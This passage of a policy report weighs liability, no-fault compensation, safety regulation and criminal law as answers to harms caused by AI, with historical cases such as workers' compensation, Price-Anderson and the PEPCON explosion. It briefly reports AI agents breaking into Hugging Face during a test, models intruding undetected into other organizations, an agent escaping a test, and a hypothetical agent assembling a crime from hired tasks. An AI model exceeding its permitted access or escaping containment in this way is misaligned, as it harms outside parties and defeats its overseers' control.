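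Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so victims in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Two American bills

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, and it went to committee. The bill would make every AI system a product under federal law. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court. A company like the wholesaler might not be able to, because the list of who may sue omits companies, even though the bill elsewhere defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation.

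The bill covers financial loss and emotional distress as well as physical injury, so it would help an individual whom an AI sales agent had defrauded. A victim could bring any of four claims against a developer:

- It designed the system without reasonable care. The victim would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design, but a court could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.
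- It failed to take reasonable care over warnings.
- It broke an express promise about the system.
- It distributed a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, in which case it would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

The fourth claim sounds like the strict liability that applies to exploding bottles. But the bill gives no test for a dangerous condition, and courts might go back to weighing risks against benefits. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. This defense would not cover changes the developer had authorized or should have anticipated, which makes it narrower than the one in *Robinson*. The bill would also void contract terms that waive victims' rights. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development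 (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm occurred before then.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which covers harm caused by AI agents, is at an earlier stage. On October 7, 2026, Targeted News Service carried her announcement of a discussion draft. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Reasonable care would be no defense, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The draft therefore goes further than most product liability law, where a victim who claims a design was defective usually has to show that a better one was worth its cost.

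Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants developers to be liable, but thinks existing law would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that some legal experts doubt existing product liability law is strong enough. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* against writing new statutes for each technology, because legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop and large companies tend to shape the rules. He would instead let judges apply general tort law case by case. That would leave victims waiting for courts to agree on whether AI is a product.

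### When nobody has sold a product

Ramakrishnan objects that treating AI as a product under liability law directs jurors to the finished product, when the developer's mistake may have been in how it tested or monitored the model. Developers discover many of a model's traits through training rather than choosing them, so a question about "an alternative design" may confuse a jury. The AI LEAD Act addresses much of this by defining design to include training data, testing, auditing and unexpected behaviors. It is less clear whether that definition would cover careless monitoring of users after release.

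A larger limit is that American product liability applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products. Someone who publishes a model for free, with no commercial motive, is almost certainly not covered. A company that gives a model away to promote its other services may be covered, although Ramakrishnan considers this unsettled. He warns against extending the law to all free releases, because everyone in a chain of distribution can be liable for a defect, and that would include a hobbyist who built an app on someone else's model. The European directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

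There is also no sale when an insider steals a model because the developer guarded it badly, or when a developer lends a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security. Negligence law can cover both cases. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognized that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

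The most important gap may be models that a developer uses only inside the company. OpenAI had not sold the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so Hugging Face could not rely on ordinary American product liability, however defective the agents were. The AI LEAD Act includes developers that build systems for their own use, but its test for a defective design applies at the time of sale or distribution, and an internal model may never be sold or distributed. The European directive may reach further, because it also covers products that a company puts into service commercially without selling them. However, a company such as Hugging Face still could not claim under it.

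## The case for no-fault compensation schemes

Under negligence, strict liability and product liability, the victim must find a defendant and sue. Lawsuits after an industrial disaster can take years, as they did after PEPCON, while rent and medical bills come due within weeks.

A no-fault compensation scheme pays people hurt in a certain type of accident without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless or any product was defective. Supporters argue that most victims need prompt, certain payment more than a chance of full damages, and that lawsuits waste money on arguments about blame. Their case is strongest where the cause of an injury is hard to establish. Yoshikawa (2020), in *Sharing the Costs of Artificial Intelligence*, expects this to be common with AI, because courts will struggle to trace an injury to someone's negligence or a product's defect.

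### The defenses that defeated injured workers

In the nineteenth century, American workers hurt on the job had to prove that their employer had been negligent. The usual witnesses were fellow workers, who were reluctant to testify against the employer, according to *Historical Development of Workmen's Compensation* (2021). Even a worker who could prove negligence might lose to one of three defenses:

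- Fellow servant: the employer was not liable if another employee had caused the accident.
- Assumption of risk: the employer was not liable if the worker had known of the danger and taken the job anyway.
- Contributory negligence: the employer was not liable if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident.

In 1837 a switchman's mistake derailed a train in Massachusetts and disabled a railroad worker named Farwell. Farwell, who had done nothing wrong, sued the company for $10,000. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled against him, reasoning that he had accepted the risk when he took the job and was already paid more for it, as Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013) recounts.

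Fishback, an economic historian at the University of Arizona, writes that dangerous jobs did pay somewhat more, as Shaw had argued, but that workers had few ways to buy accident insurance with the extra money. In samples of fatal accidents, only about half of the families received anything, and those that did got about one year's income on average. Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* describes how reformers strongly opposed all three defenses by the first decade of the twentieth century.

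### The bargain in workers' compensation

New York set up a commission in 1909 to study the problem. The commission called the existing system "wasteful, uncertain and productive of antagonism between workmen and employers," and proposed that employers in dangerous trades pay for accidents regardless of fault and recover the cost through their prices. In 1910 the legislature enacted such a law for eight occupations, with an exception for serious and willful misconduct by the worker.

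The New York Court of Appeals struck the law down in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (1911). The court conceded that the economic arguments were strong, but held that making an employer pay when it had done nothing wrong deprived the employer of property without due process and amounted to "taking the property of A and giving it to B." New York then amended its constitution and passed a new compulsory law in 1913.

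That law reached the US Supreme Court after Jacob White, a night watchman for the New York Central Railroad, died in an accident at work in September 1914. In *New York Central R. Co. v. White* (1917), the Court upheld an award to his widow. It held that a state may set aside the old rules on employers' liability, at least if it provides a reasonably just substitute. Employers had lost their three defenses, and workers had lost the chance of higher damages but gained a right to moderate payments through a quick and inexpensive procedure.

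According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the state's compensation commission found that White had been on duty, in a place where his job allowed him to be, and that his injury arose from his work. These findings were enough for compensation, so nobody had to investigate whether the railroad had been careless.

Workers' compensation helps workers with weak evidence at the expense of those with strong evidence. Suppose a forklift injures a warehouse worker who earns $900 a week, and she cannot work for 20 weeks. Workers' compensation pays for her treatment and replaces up to about two-thirds of her wages, or $600 a week, for a total of $12,000. In a negligence suit, she might claim $18,000 in lost wages and $22,000 for pain. If she had a one in four chance of winning, that $40,000 claim would be worth only $10,000 on average, before she paid a lawyer. But if she had an 80 percent chance, the claim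 would be worth $32,000, and workers' compensation would leave her $20,000 worse off.

The New York law also required employers to guarantee that they could pay compensation, by insuring with a state fund or a private insurer or by proving that they could pay claims themselves. If an employer failed to do this, its injured workers could sue it, and it could not use the three defenses.

Most states adopted similar laws between 1911 and 1920. Employers supported them to escape unpredictable jury awards, and insurers expected more business. Fishback finds that a typical injured worker received more than before. But the wages of non-union workers fell when the laws took effect, so these workers paid for part of the improvement. A scheme for AI could pass some of its cost to users through higher prices, but a firm neither pays nor charges third parties, so it has no wage or price to adjust in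 advance.

### Who pays when the employer is immune

Under the exclusive remedy rule, an injured worker cannot also sue the employer. The rule can shift costs to other companies, as it did after a 1967 explosion in Henderson, the same town as PEPCON. Stauffer Chemical ran a plant there for Montrose Chemical. One night benzene leaked from a pipe near an electric utility cart with its ignition on. Cleo Sharrock, an employee sitting on the cart, accidentally touched the accelerator and caused a spark. The explosion severely injured Sharrock and his colleague John Schupbach, who died a week later.

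Both men's claims under Nevada's compensation law succeeded, but that law barred them from suing Stauffer or Montrose. Sharrock and Schupbach's family instead sued Outboard Marine, which had made the cart. Outboard knew the cart was unsafe in hazardous areas but had put no warning on it. A jury awarded Sharrock $738,443 and Schupbach's survivors $480,234. It found Outboard 25 percent at fault and Stauffer and Montrose 37.5 percent each.

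Outboard wanted the two chemical companies to reimburse it. In *Outboard Marine Corp. v. Schupbach* (1977), the Supreme Court of Nevada rejected this claim because the compensation law freed employers from any further liability for the accident. An employer might still owe a supplier money if it had a separate duty to that supplier, but buying a cart did not create one. Outboard therefore had to pay both judgments in full, about $1.22 million. A quarter of that would have been about $305,000. The justices said the complaint of unfairness had "some appeal" but that only the legislature could change the law.

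The same thing could happen under a compensation scheme for AI. If the scheme protected deployers but not developers from lawsuits, a victim who wanted more than the scheme paid would sue the developer. The developer might then have to pay for harm that was mostly the deployer's fault.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress took a different approach to nuclear accidents, which could injure far more people outside the plant than inside it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 puts all liability to the public on the plant operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Lawyers call this channeling. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defenses.

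The act removes most of the argument about blame, but it is not a pure no-fault scheme, because courts still award the damages and victims must show that the accident caused their losses. It would also prevent many disputes between insurers like those that followed PEPCON, since ordinary property insurance in the United States excludes nuclear accidents.

In return, the act caps what the industry must pay. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of compulsory cover:

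- Each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. In 2025 the average premium was about $1.5 million a year per site, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which the US nuclear regulator publishes.
- If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million.

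Together the layers provide about $16.3 billion per accident. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the act does not specify where the money would come from.

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor causes $6 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurance pays the first $500 million. The remaining $5.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, comes to about $57.9 million each. Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the money would arrive over three years. An accident that caused $20 billion of damage would use up both layers:

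| Source of payment | $6 billion accident | $20 billion accident |
|---|---:|---:|
| The plant's own insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor owners | $5.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Left for Congress to consider | none | $3.7 billion |

At the maximum annual rate, the reactor owners would need about seven years to pay their share of the larger accident, so guaranteed payment can still be slow.

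The owner of the reactor that failed pays no more toward the second layer than the owner of a reactor 2,000 miles away. In the $6 billion accident, its $57.9 million share would cover about 1 percent of the damage. The prospect of losing its plant and having to clean up the site gives the owner good reason to be careful, but its liability to the public adds little to that.

No accident has yet required payments beyond the first layer. The largest number of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return any unspent money, which some did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In all, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Although the scheme covered living expenses quickly, lawsuits over the effects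 of the accident continued until 2003.

### Texas City and payment by Congress

The explosion at Texas City, Texas, shows what can happen when victims have to rely on Congress. On April 16, 1947, a fire broke out on the *Grandcamp*, a French ship carrying about 2,300 tons of ammonium nitrate fertilizer. The cargo detonated and set off more fires and explosions, and at least 581 people died. The fertilizer came from a federal program, and a lawsuit against the government covered 8,485 victims, according to Brewminate's *The Texas City Disaster of 1947*.

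The victims sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that let people sue the federal government for some torts. They won at trial but lost on appeal. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court ruled against them by four votes to three. The Act does not allow claims over officials' policy choices, and the majority held that this exemption covered the decision to make, bag and ship the fertilizer. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that "this was a man-made disaster," as ABA Journal's *April 16, 1947* reports. Suits against France, which owned the ship, also failed, according to Texapedia's *Texas City Disaster*.

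Eight years after the 1947 Texas City explosion, Congress accepted "compassionate responsibility" for the losses and told the Secretary of the Army to settle claims (*Public Law 378*, 1955). According to US Deadly Events' *1947 — April 16-17, Grandcamp Ammonium Nitrate Explos./Fire, Texas City, TX*, 1,394 victims received about $17 million, an average of roughly $12,000 each, for an explosion that did an estimated $100 million of damage. Congress provided further relief in 1959 (*Public Law 86-381*). In 1974, 27 years after the explosion, it passed a law to pay one claimant $12,500 (*Private Law 93-81*).

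The relief act did not require victims to prove fault. But they had no right to the money until Congress chose to grant it, and nobody had paid premiums toward it.

### Proposals for AI

Yoshikawa's plan is the broadest. He would copy New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which covers personal injuries whatever their cause. Under his version, general taxes would fund compensation for all accidental personal injuries, people could no longer bring tort claims for them, and safety regulation would continue.

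*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes keeping lawsuits and adding a fund for people who cannot realistically win one, either because nobody could have foreseen what an AI system did or because the case would cost too much to bring. The fund is modelled on the guarantee schemes that protect customers when a financial firm fails, and the AI industry would provide at least part of the money.

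Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* also argues for no-fault schemes, on the grounds that AI harms can be too diffuse for either negligence or strict liability. Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* makes a narrower proposal for regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new technology under a regulator's supervision with temporary exemptions from some laws. If a firm follows the sandbox's rules and someone is still hurt, the state would help compensate the victim. This is easier to justify than a general fund, because the state allowed the experiment and knows which firms are taking part.

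Other writers compare frontier AI to nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, though it accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) offers the most developed plan. He would make the developer strictly and exclusively liable for a "critical AI occurrence," an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The law would cap this liability and require developers to insure against it.

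Trout's plan follows Price-Anderson closely, including its channeling of liability. A victim would know whom to sue, and a deployer could not end up in Outboard Marine's position. But a careless deployer would also escape liability. Trout accepts this because he thinks that developers can usually prevent such accidents more cheaply and that deployers will have less control as models become more autonomous.

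Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models if the developers meet safety standards set by government-authorized private bodies. Workers' compensation also limits lawsuits, but it pays injured people in return. Under Ball's plan, the public would instead get safer development, and someone harmed by a criminal using a certified model could sue only the criminal.

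### Who would contribute

Workers' compensation premiums are easy to set because every employer has a payroll and insurers know roughly how dangerous each trade is. Price-Anderson contributions can be set per reactor. The fewer the contributors, the more each must pay. Raising $15 billion from 95 reactors takes about $158 million per reactor, but if five AI developers split the same amount equally, each would owe $3 billion. A large company might be able to pay that, but a smaller one might go bankrupt because of someone else's accident.

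Adding deployers would spread the cost, but there are far more of them and their risks vary widely. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI, regardless of fault. One of his reasons is that health and disability insurers do not charge customers more for using AI products, so consumers have no financial incentive to avoid the dangerous ones. His rule would not cover financial losses, such as those from a data breach.

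Governments could contribute too. Under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, private insurance covers at least €700 million, the country concerned adds at least €500 million, and other member states add at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Yoshikawa would use only public money. That guarantees payment to victims, but a developer would pay the same amount however many people it injured, so his plan depends on regulators to keep AI safe.

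A fund that charged every developer the same amount would have a similar weakness. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticizes the fees the US government once charged nuclear plants for its guarantee. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. For AI risks too large for private insurers, he proposes a government program that charges developers a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of its risk.

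The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers. Suppose the survey asks whether a training run of a certain size has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and respondents also predict how others will answer. If the average prediction is that 20 percent will say yes, and 35 percent do, those who said yes earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each respondent does best by answering honestly as long as most others are honest too.

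Developers would still want low estimates, because these would reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. A harder problem is that the bonus rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong, and their estimates would be hard to check with so few disasters to learn from. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

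### What would trigger payment

Workplace accidents and radiation releases from licensed plants are fairly easy to recognize, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident." For example, a patient may die after a doctor relies on a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis, or a criminal may use a model to write more convincing scam emails. A fund would have to decide whether AI had caused the loss or had merely been involved, and that could take as much expert evidence as the lawsuit the fund was supposed to replace.

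Trout suggests that a critical AI occurrence could be defined by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or what the accident damaged (such as critical infrastructure). A minimum loss would be the easiest test to apply, but it would exclude people seriously injured in small accidents. Also covering events that could easily have been catastrophic would include some of these people, but a court would then have to judge what might have happened.

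Workers' compensation suggests that a no-fault scheme can start with a narrow definition of injury and widen it later. The early laws covered mainly accidents. California began to cover occupational diseases in 1915. Twenty-three states covered at least some of these diseases by 1939, and all states did by the 1980s. Some states have since added disabilities caused by psychological stress at work. A scheme for AI might begin with physical injuries from robots and vehicles and consider later whether to cover harm that builds up over months of conversation with a chatbot. Until then, people harmed by chatbots in this way would still have to sue.

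Yoshikawa's plan avoids the problem, because an injured person would receive the same payment whether or not AI was involved. But a country would have to replace most of its personal injury law to adopt it. The plan also would not compensate Hugging Face, or a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent, since neither has suffered a personal injury.

### Whether a cap subsidizes risk

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy because it spares nuclear companies the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima, Japan, released radiation from three reactors, and media estimates put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the system gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers.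 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that the system has earned the government a modest net profit, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform in a very large accident, since none has occurred under it.

Henson wants to cap AI companies' liability, and Weil opposes a cap. Trout defends a cap by arguing that a company can never pay more than it has, so its liability is limited anyway. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay on their own and require them to carry insurance up to that amount.

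Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $60 billion accident, and the law caps its liability at $40 billion. If the developer can pay the full $60 billion, the cap reduces its expected costs from $60 million a year to $40 million, a subsidy of $20 million a year. But if it has only $10 billion, its expected costs without a cap or insurance are $10 million a year. Compulsory insurance up to the cap would raise them to about $40 million and give victims an extra $30 billion after an accident. Trout's argument is therefore convincing for most developers but weaker for one as rich as Google.

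Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less without making them more careful. Weil may see that as a reason for unlimited liability, since he thinks it can be right to delay a dangerous release. Trout gives more weight to the benefits of AI that developers cannot charge for, which he thinks justify keeping premiums affordable.

Someone must still bear the losses above a cap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that the government cover them. It calls this the third tier of Price-Anderson, although the act promises only that Congress will consider further relief. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so they should charge for that help in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that a well-designed government guarantee can work like a tax on risk, but warns that poor design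 can encourage recklessness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that, in return for its guarantee, the government could require developers to pay premiums, improve their security and disclose more about their systems.

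## The case for safety rules and penalties

Lawsuits and compensation funds both pay people after an accident. Supporters of safety regulation want firms to follow rules beforehand, with penalties for breaking them even if nobody gets hurt. The steelworkers' union had no such rules to point to when it criticized PEPCON's plant a year before the explosion. Mike Wright recalled in the email discussion that Langerman joined that neither the state safety agency nor the local authorities took the union's report seriously. Nobody could have sued either, because no one had yet been harmed.

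Steven Shavell, the economist who made the activity-level argument, set out the case for regulation in 1984. The threat of damages does little to make a firm careful if the firm could not pay them or expects that victims will never trace the harm to it. In either situation, an inspector who finds a blocked relief valve can order a repair without proving that the valve would have caused an explosion. But regulators usually know less about a process than the people who run it, so a rule may be too strict for one plant and too lax for another. Inspections also cost money, even at plants that would never have had an accident. Shavell concluded that using regulation and liability together is often best for society.

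### From PEPCON to federal law

After the explosion, the union used its accident report to lobby the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for a standard on hazardous processes. When that failed, the union took the report to Congress, Wright wrote.

Congress also had larger disasters to consider. *Some international perspectives on legislation for the management of human-induced safety risks* traces the legislation to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) comparison of American chemical accidents of the 1980s with Bhopal. In October 1989, an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people.

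The Clean Air Act Amendments became law on November 15, 1990. They required OSHA to issue a process safety standard to protect workers, required EPA to write rules on accidents that could affect the public, and created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidents. According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management*, the agency had proposed a standard about four months earlier, so the union's lobbying of OSHA may have been less of a failure than Wright remembered. But OSHA could have dropped that proposal until the law required it to issue a standard.

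OSHA (1992) then published its Process Safety Management standard, which took effect on May 26 of that year, and EPA's Risk Management Program followed in 1996. Nevada had acted before both agencies. A state union leader quoted in the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Legislative Commission's Subcommittee on Industrial Explosions* (2002) said that PEPCON had led to a 1991 state law on handling hazardous materials.

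OSHA's standard covers any site with at least 7,500 pounds of ammonium perchlorate, and PEPCON held more than a thousand times that amount. EPA's program covers only listed toxic and flammable substances, which do not include ammonium perchlorate. Today, a plant like PEPCON would therefore have to follow OSHA's detailed rules for protecting workers, but would not have to file a plan with EPA for protecting the neighbors, who made up most of the injured in 1988. The Clean Air Act's general duty to prevent accidental releases could still apply.

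### What a covered plant must do

Few of these rules specify how far apart to put the tanks. They regulate how a plant manages danger, because regulators had come to see poor management as the underlying cause of most chemical process accidents, as Elliott (2007) explains. The main duties are:

- **Hazard analysis.** A team that includes someone with experience of the process works out what could go wrong, what would follow, and which safeguards would stop it. The plant starts with its riskiest processes and updates each analysis at least every five years. It must also record the largest quantity of each chemical it intends to hold.
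- **Control of changes.** Before changing a chemical, a piece of equipment or a procedure, the plant must review the effect on safety in writing and train the workers it affects.
- **Incident investigation.** The plant must start investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one.
- **Emergency planning.** The plant must plan for evacuation and other responses. Under EPA's program, it must also analyze a worst-case release, coordinate with local emergency services, and send EPA a plan that includes its accident history.

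ISHN's *OSHA process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* also lists written operating procedures, training and safety reviews before startup among OSHA's requirements. EPA's requirements depend on how dangerous a process is. They are minimal if the process has had no recent off-site accident and its worst-case accident would not reach homes or schools. The strictest level is almost identical to OSHA's standard.

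At PEPCON, a hazard analysis would have had to deal with the growing stockpile, the fiberglass walls and the gas main. It might still have missed the danger of detonation, which the company denied.

### How well the programs work

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) counts 147 reportable accidents among 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 and 81 among 11,510 in 2023. The rate fell roughly 40 percent, from about 11.9 to 7.0 accidents per thousand facilities. The decline is encouraging, but it might have happened even without the rules as equipment improved.

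Earlier evidence has the same limitation. EHS Today's *Process Safety* cites a 1998 review by the consultants J&H Marsh & McLennan, which found a "sharp drop" in the number and size of large property losses from 1992 through 1996. The consultants thought process safety programs in the United States and elsewhere had very likely contributed to the drop.

Comparing places with different rules would be a better test. In 2019, the EPA looked at states and localities that made plants consider safer technologies and found that their accident rates were no lower than the national rate. It later examined New Jersey, which has such rules, but the relevant industries there had at most two accidents a year, too few to support a conclusion. Rules for frontier AI would be even harder to evaluate this way, because there are only a few developers with a short accident record.

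Serious accidents still happen at plants covered by OSHA's standard. In 2005, almost thirteen years after it took effect, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. EHS Today reports that the standard did not apply to the chemicals that exploded at a Napp Technologies plant in New Jersey in 1995, because they were not on OSHA's list. A law that covers only AI models above a certain size could miss a smaller model with an unexpected ability.

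Regulators also have to know that a plant exists. An explosion at Depressurized Technologies International in Minden, Nevada, killed one worker and injured four others. The county required no business license, and according to the minutes from 2002, the state safety agency had no way of knowing the company was operating there. The company had no workers' compensation insurance, so a state fund for uninsured employers had to cover the claims.

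### EPA's changing rules

OSHA's standard has been in force since 1992, but EPA's program has changed with each recent administration. According to *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (Emerson, Rice and colleagues, 2026), EPA added requirements in 2017, made cuts in 2019, added a larger set of requirements in 2024 and proposed in February 2026 to reverse most of them.

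The 2024 rule required refineries and chemical manufacturers to study safer technologies, and it required some of them to adopt at least one practicable measure. It also required an outside audit after an accident. The 2026 proposal would limit the technology studies to new processes. It would either drop the outside audits or require them only after two accidents in five years.

EPA estimates that its proposal would save industry about $240 million a year, and argues that no data show that the 2024 duties would prevent accidents. But plants did not have to comply with most of those duties until May 10, 2027, so data on their effects could not yet exist. For a rough comparison, explosions at a TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas, in 2019 caused about $603 million of property damage on and off the site. Preventing one accident of that size every two and a half years would offset the $240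 million a year, before counting deaths and injuries, but nobody knows whether the 2024 duties would do that.

EPA's changes were still a proposal in August 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). A court challenge to the 2024 rule is on hold while EPA decides. Firms may reasonably put off an expensive safeguard if they expect the next administration to stop requiring it. Tort law gives them less reason to wait, because it usually changes slowly.

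### An investigator with no side in the lawsuit

The Chemical Safety Board, which Congress modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes, looks for the root causes of chemical accidents, a job that nobody did at PEPCON. OSHA and EPA mainly investigate whether a company broke a rule. The board also considers causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or a culture that tolerates shortcuts, as a former OSHA official explains in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. After a fatal leak at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the board blamed deferred maintenance and poor planning and communication.

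By law, nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to fear its investigations. A public report can still help victims by showing their lawyers and experts where to look for evidence.

The board can also find patterns across companies that a single lawsuit would probably miss. In 2019, disasters struck the Port Neches plant, a refinery in Philadelphia and a storage terminal near Houston. Each began differently, but at all three sites workers could not safely reach the equipment that would have stopped the flow of chemicals. In July 2024 the board recommended that EPA and OSHA strengthen their rules on shutting off equipment remotely. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reports that both recommendations were still open in November 2026.

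The Chemical Safety Board cannot force anyone to act, although TribLive notes that companies tend to follow its guidance. It has fewer than 50 employees and has issued more than 1,000 recommendations. The White House says it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA and has repeatedly asked Congress to abolish it. Congress instead gave it $14 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior Environment and Related Agencies Summary* shows that a House bill would cut that to $8 million the following year.

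AI has no equivalent body with the power to investigate, so outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to examine and disclose. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic found intrusions by its models into three organizations only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to check its records, and that two of the organizations had not noticed.

### Penalties that need no intent

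A regulator can punish a violation without proving what caused an accident. Nobody determined what ignited the gas at the Phillips plant, but OSHA alleged 566 willful violations and sought $5.7 million in fines. Phillips paid $4 million, a record at the time, and agreed to new safety procedures under an independent consultant. In return, OSHA stopped calling the violations willful, and the company admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phillips Will Pay Record OSHA Fine for Refinery Blast*.

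OSHA can fine an employer without proving that a violation was willful. An employer commits a "serious" violation if it could have discovered the hazard with reasonable diligence. In 2025 the federal maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one.

These sums are often too small to deter. Consider the paint factory that saves $40,000 a year by going without a cooling system. If an inspector has a 1 in 20 chance of noticing in any year, the fine would have to exceed

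$40,000 ÷ (1/20) = $800,000

before the factory would expect to lose money by breaking the rule. An order to install the system, or to stop work until it is in place, may matter more than the fine.

Criminal law normally requires a guilty mind, but legislatures have made exceptions called public welfare offenses. These cover goods and activities, such as food and medicines, that can injure many people who have no way to protect themselves. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped adulterated and mislabeled drugs. The law did not require proof that he knew about them.

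The same idea underlies the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which can make an executive guilty of an offense that others in the company committed. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Acme's president, John Park, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined only $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting they knew the eggs were contaminated.

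Chemical companies face a related offense under the Clean Air Act, which makes it a crime to negligently release certain hazardous substances and thereby negligently put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act's criminal provisions expressly cover responsible corporate officers.

A similar law for AI could punish an executive who had authority over a model's containment and neglected it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) goes further and proposes strict liability offenses for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. In its example, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by hiring people online to do tasks that together amount to a crime. The user did not intend the crime, the hired people did not know about it, and the law does not recognize an agent as having a guilty mind. Krook's proposal would make the developer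 liable in such a case, but a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution could also be convicted. Allowing the defense from *Park* would reduce that risk.

### Computer crime law and AI agents

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is harder to apply to an accident. Its central offenses require someone to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to intentionally cause damage by sending code. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, the developer can argue that it intended only to run the test. The intent requirement also affects victims' claims for compensation, because they can sue under the Act only over violations of it.

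Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law." Cohen and colleagues are less sure, and point to a clause that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage." On their reading, a company might be reckless if it disabled a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it with a way to reach the internet.

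This argument is weak because the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld Robert Morris's conviction after his self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. But Morris had deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's machines. They also cite a suit against Porsche over a software update that allegedly caused unintended damage, but Porsche had meant to send the update to its customers' cars. A developer whose agent escapes from a test has not chosen to enter the victim's system.

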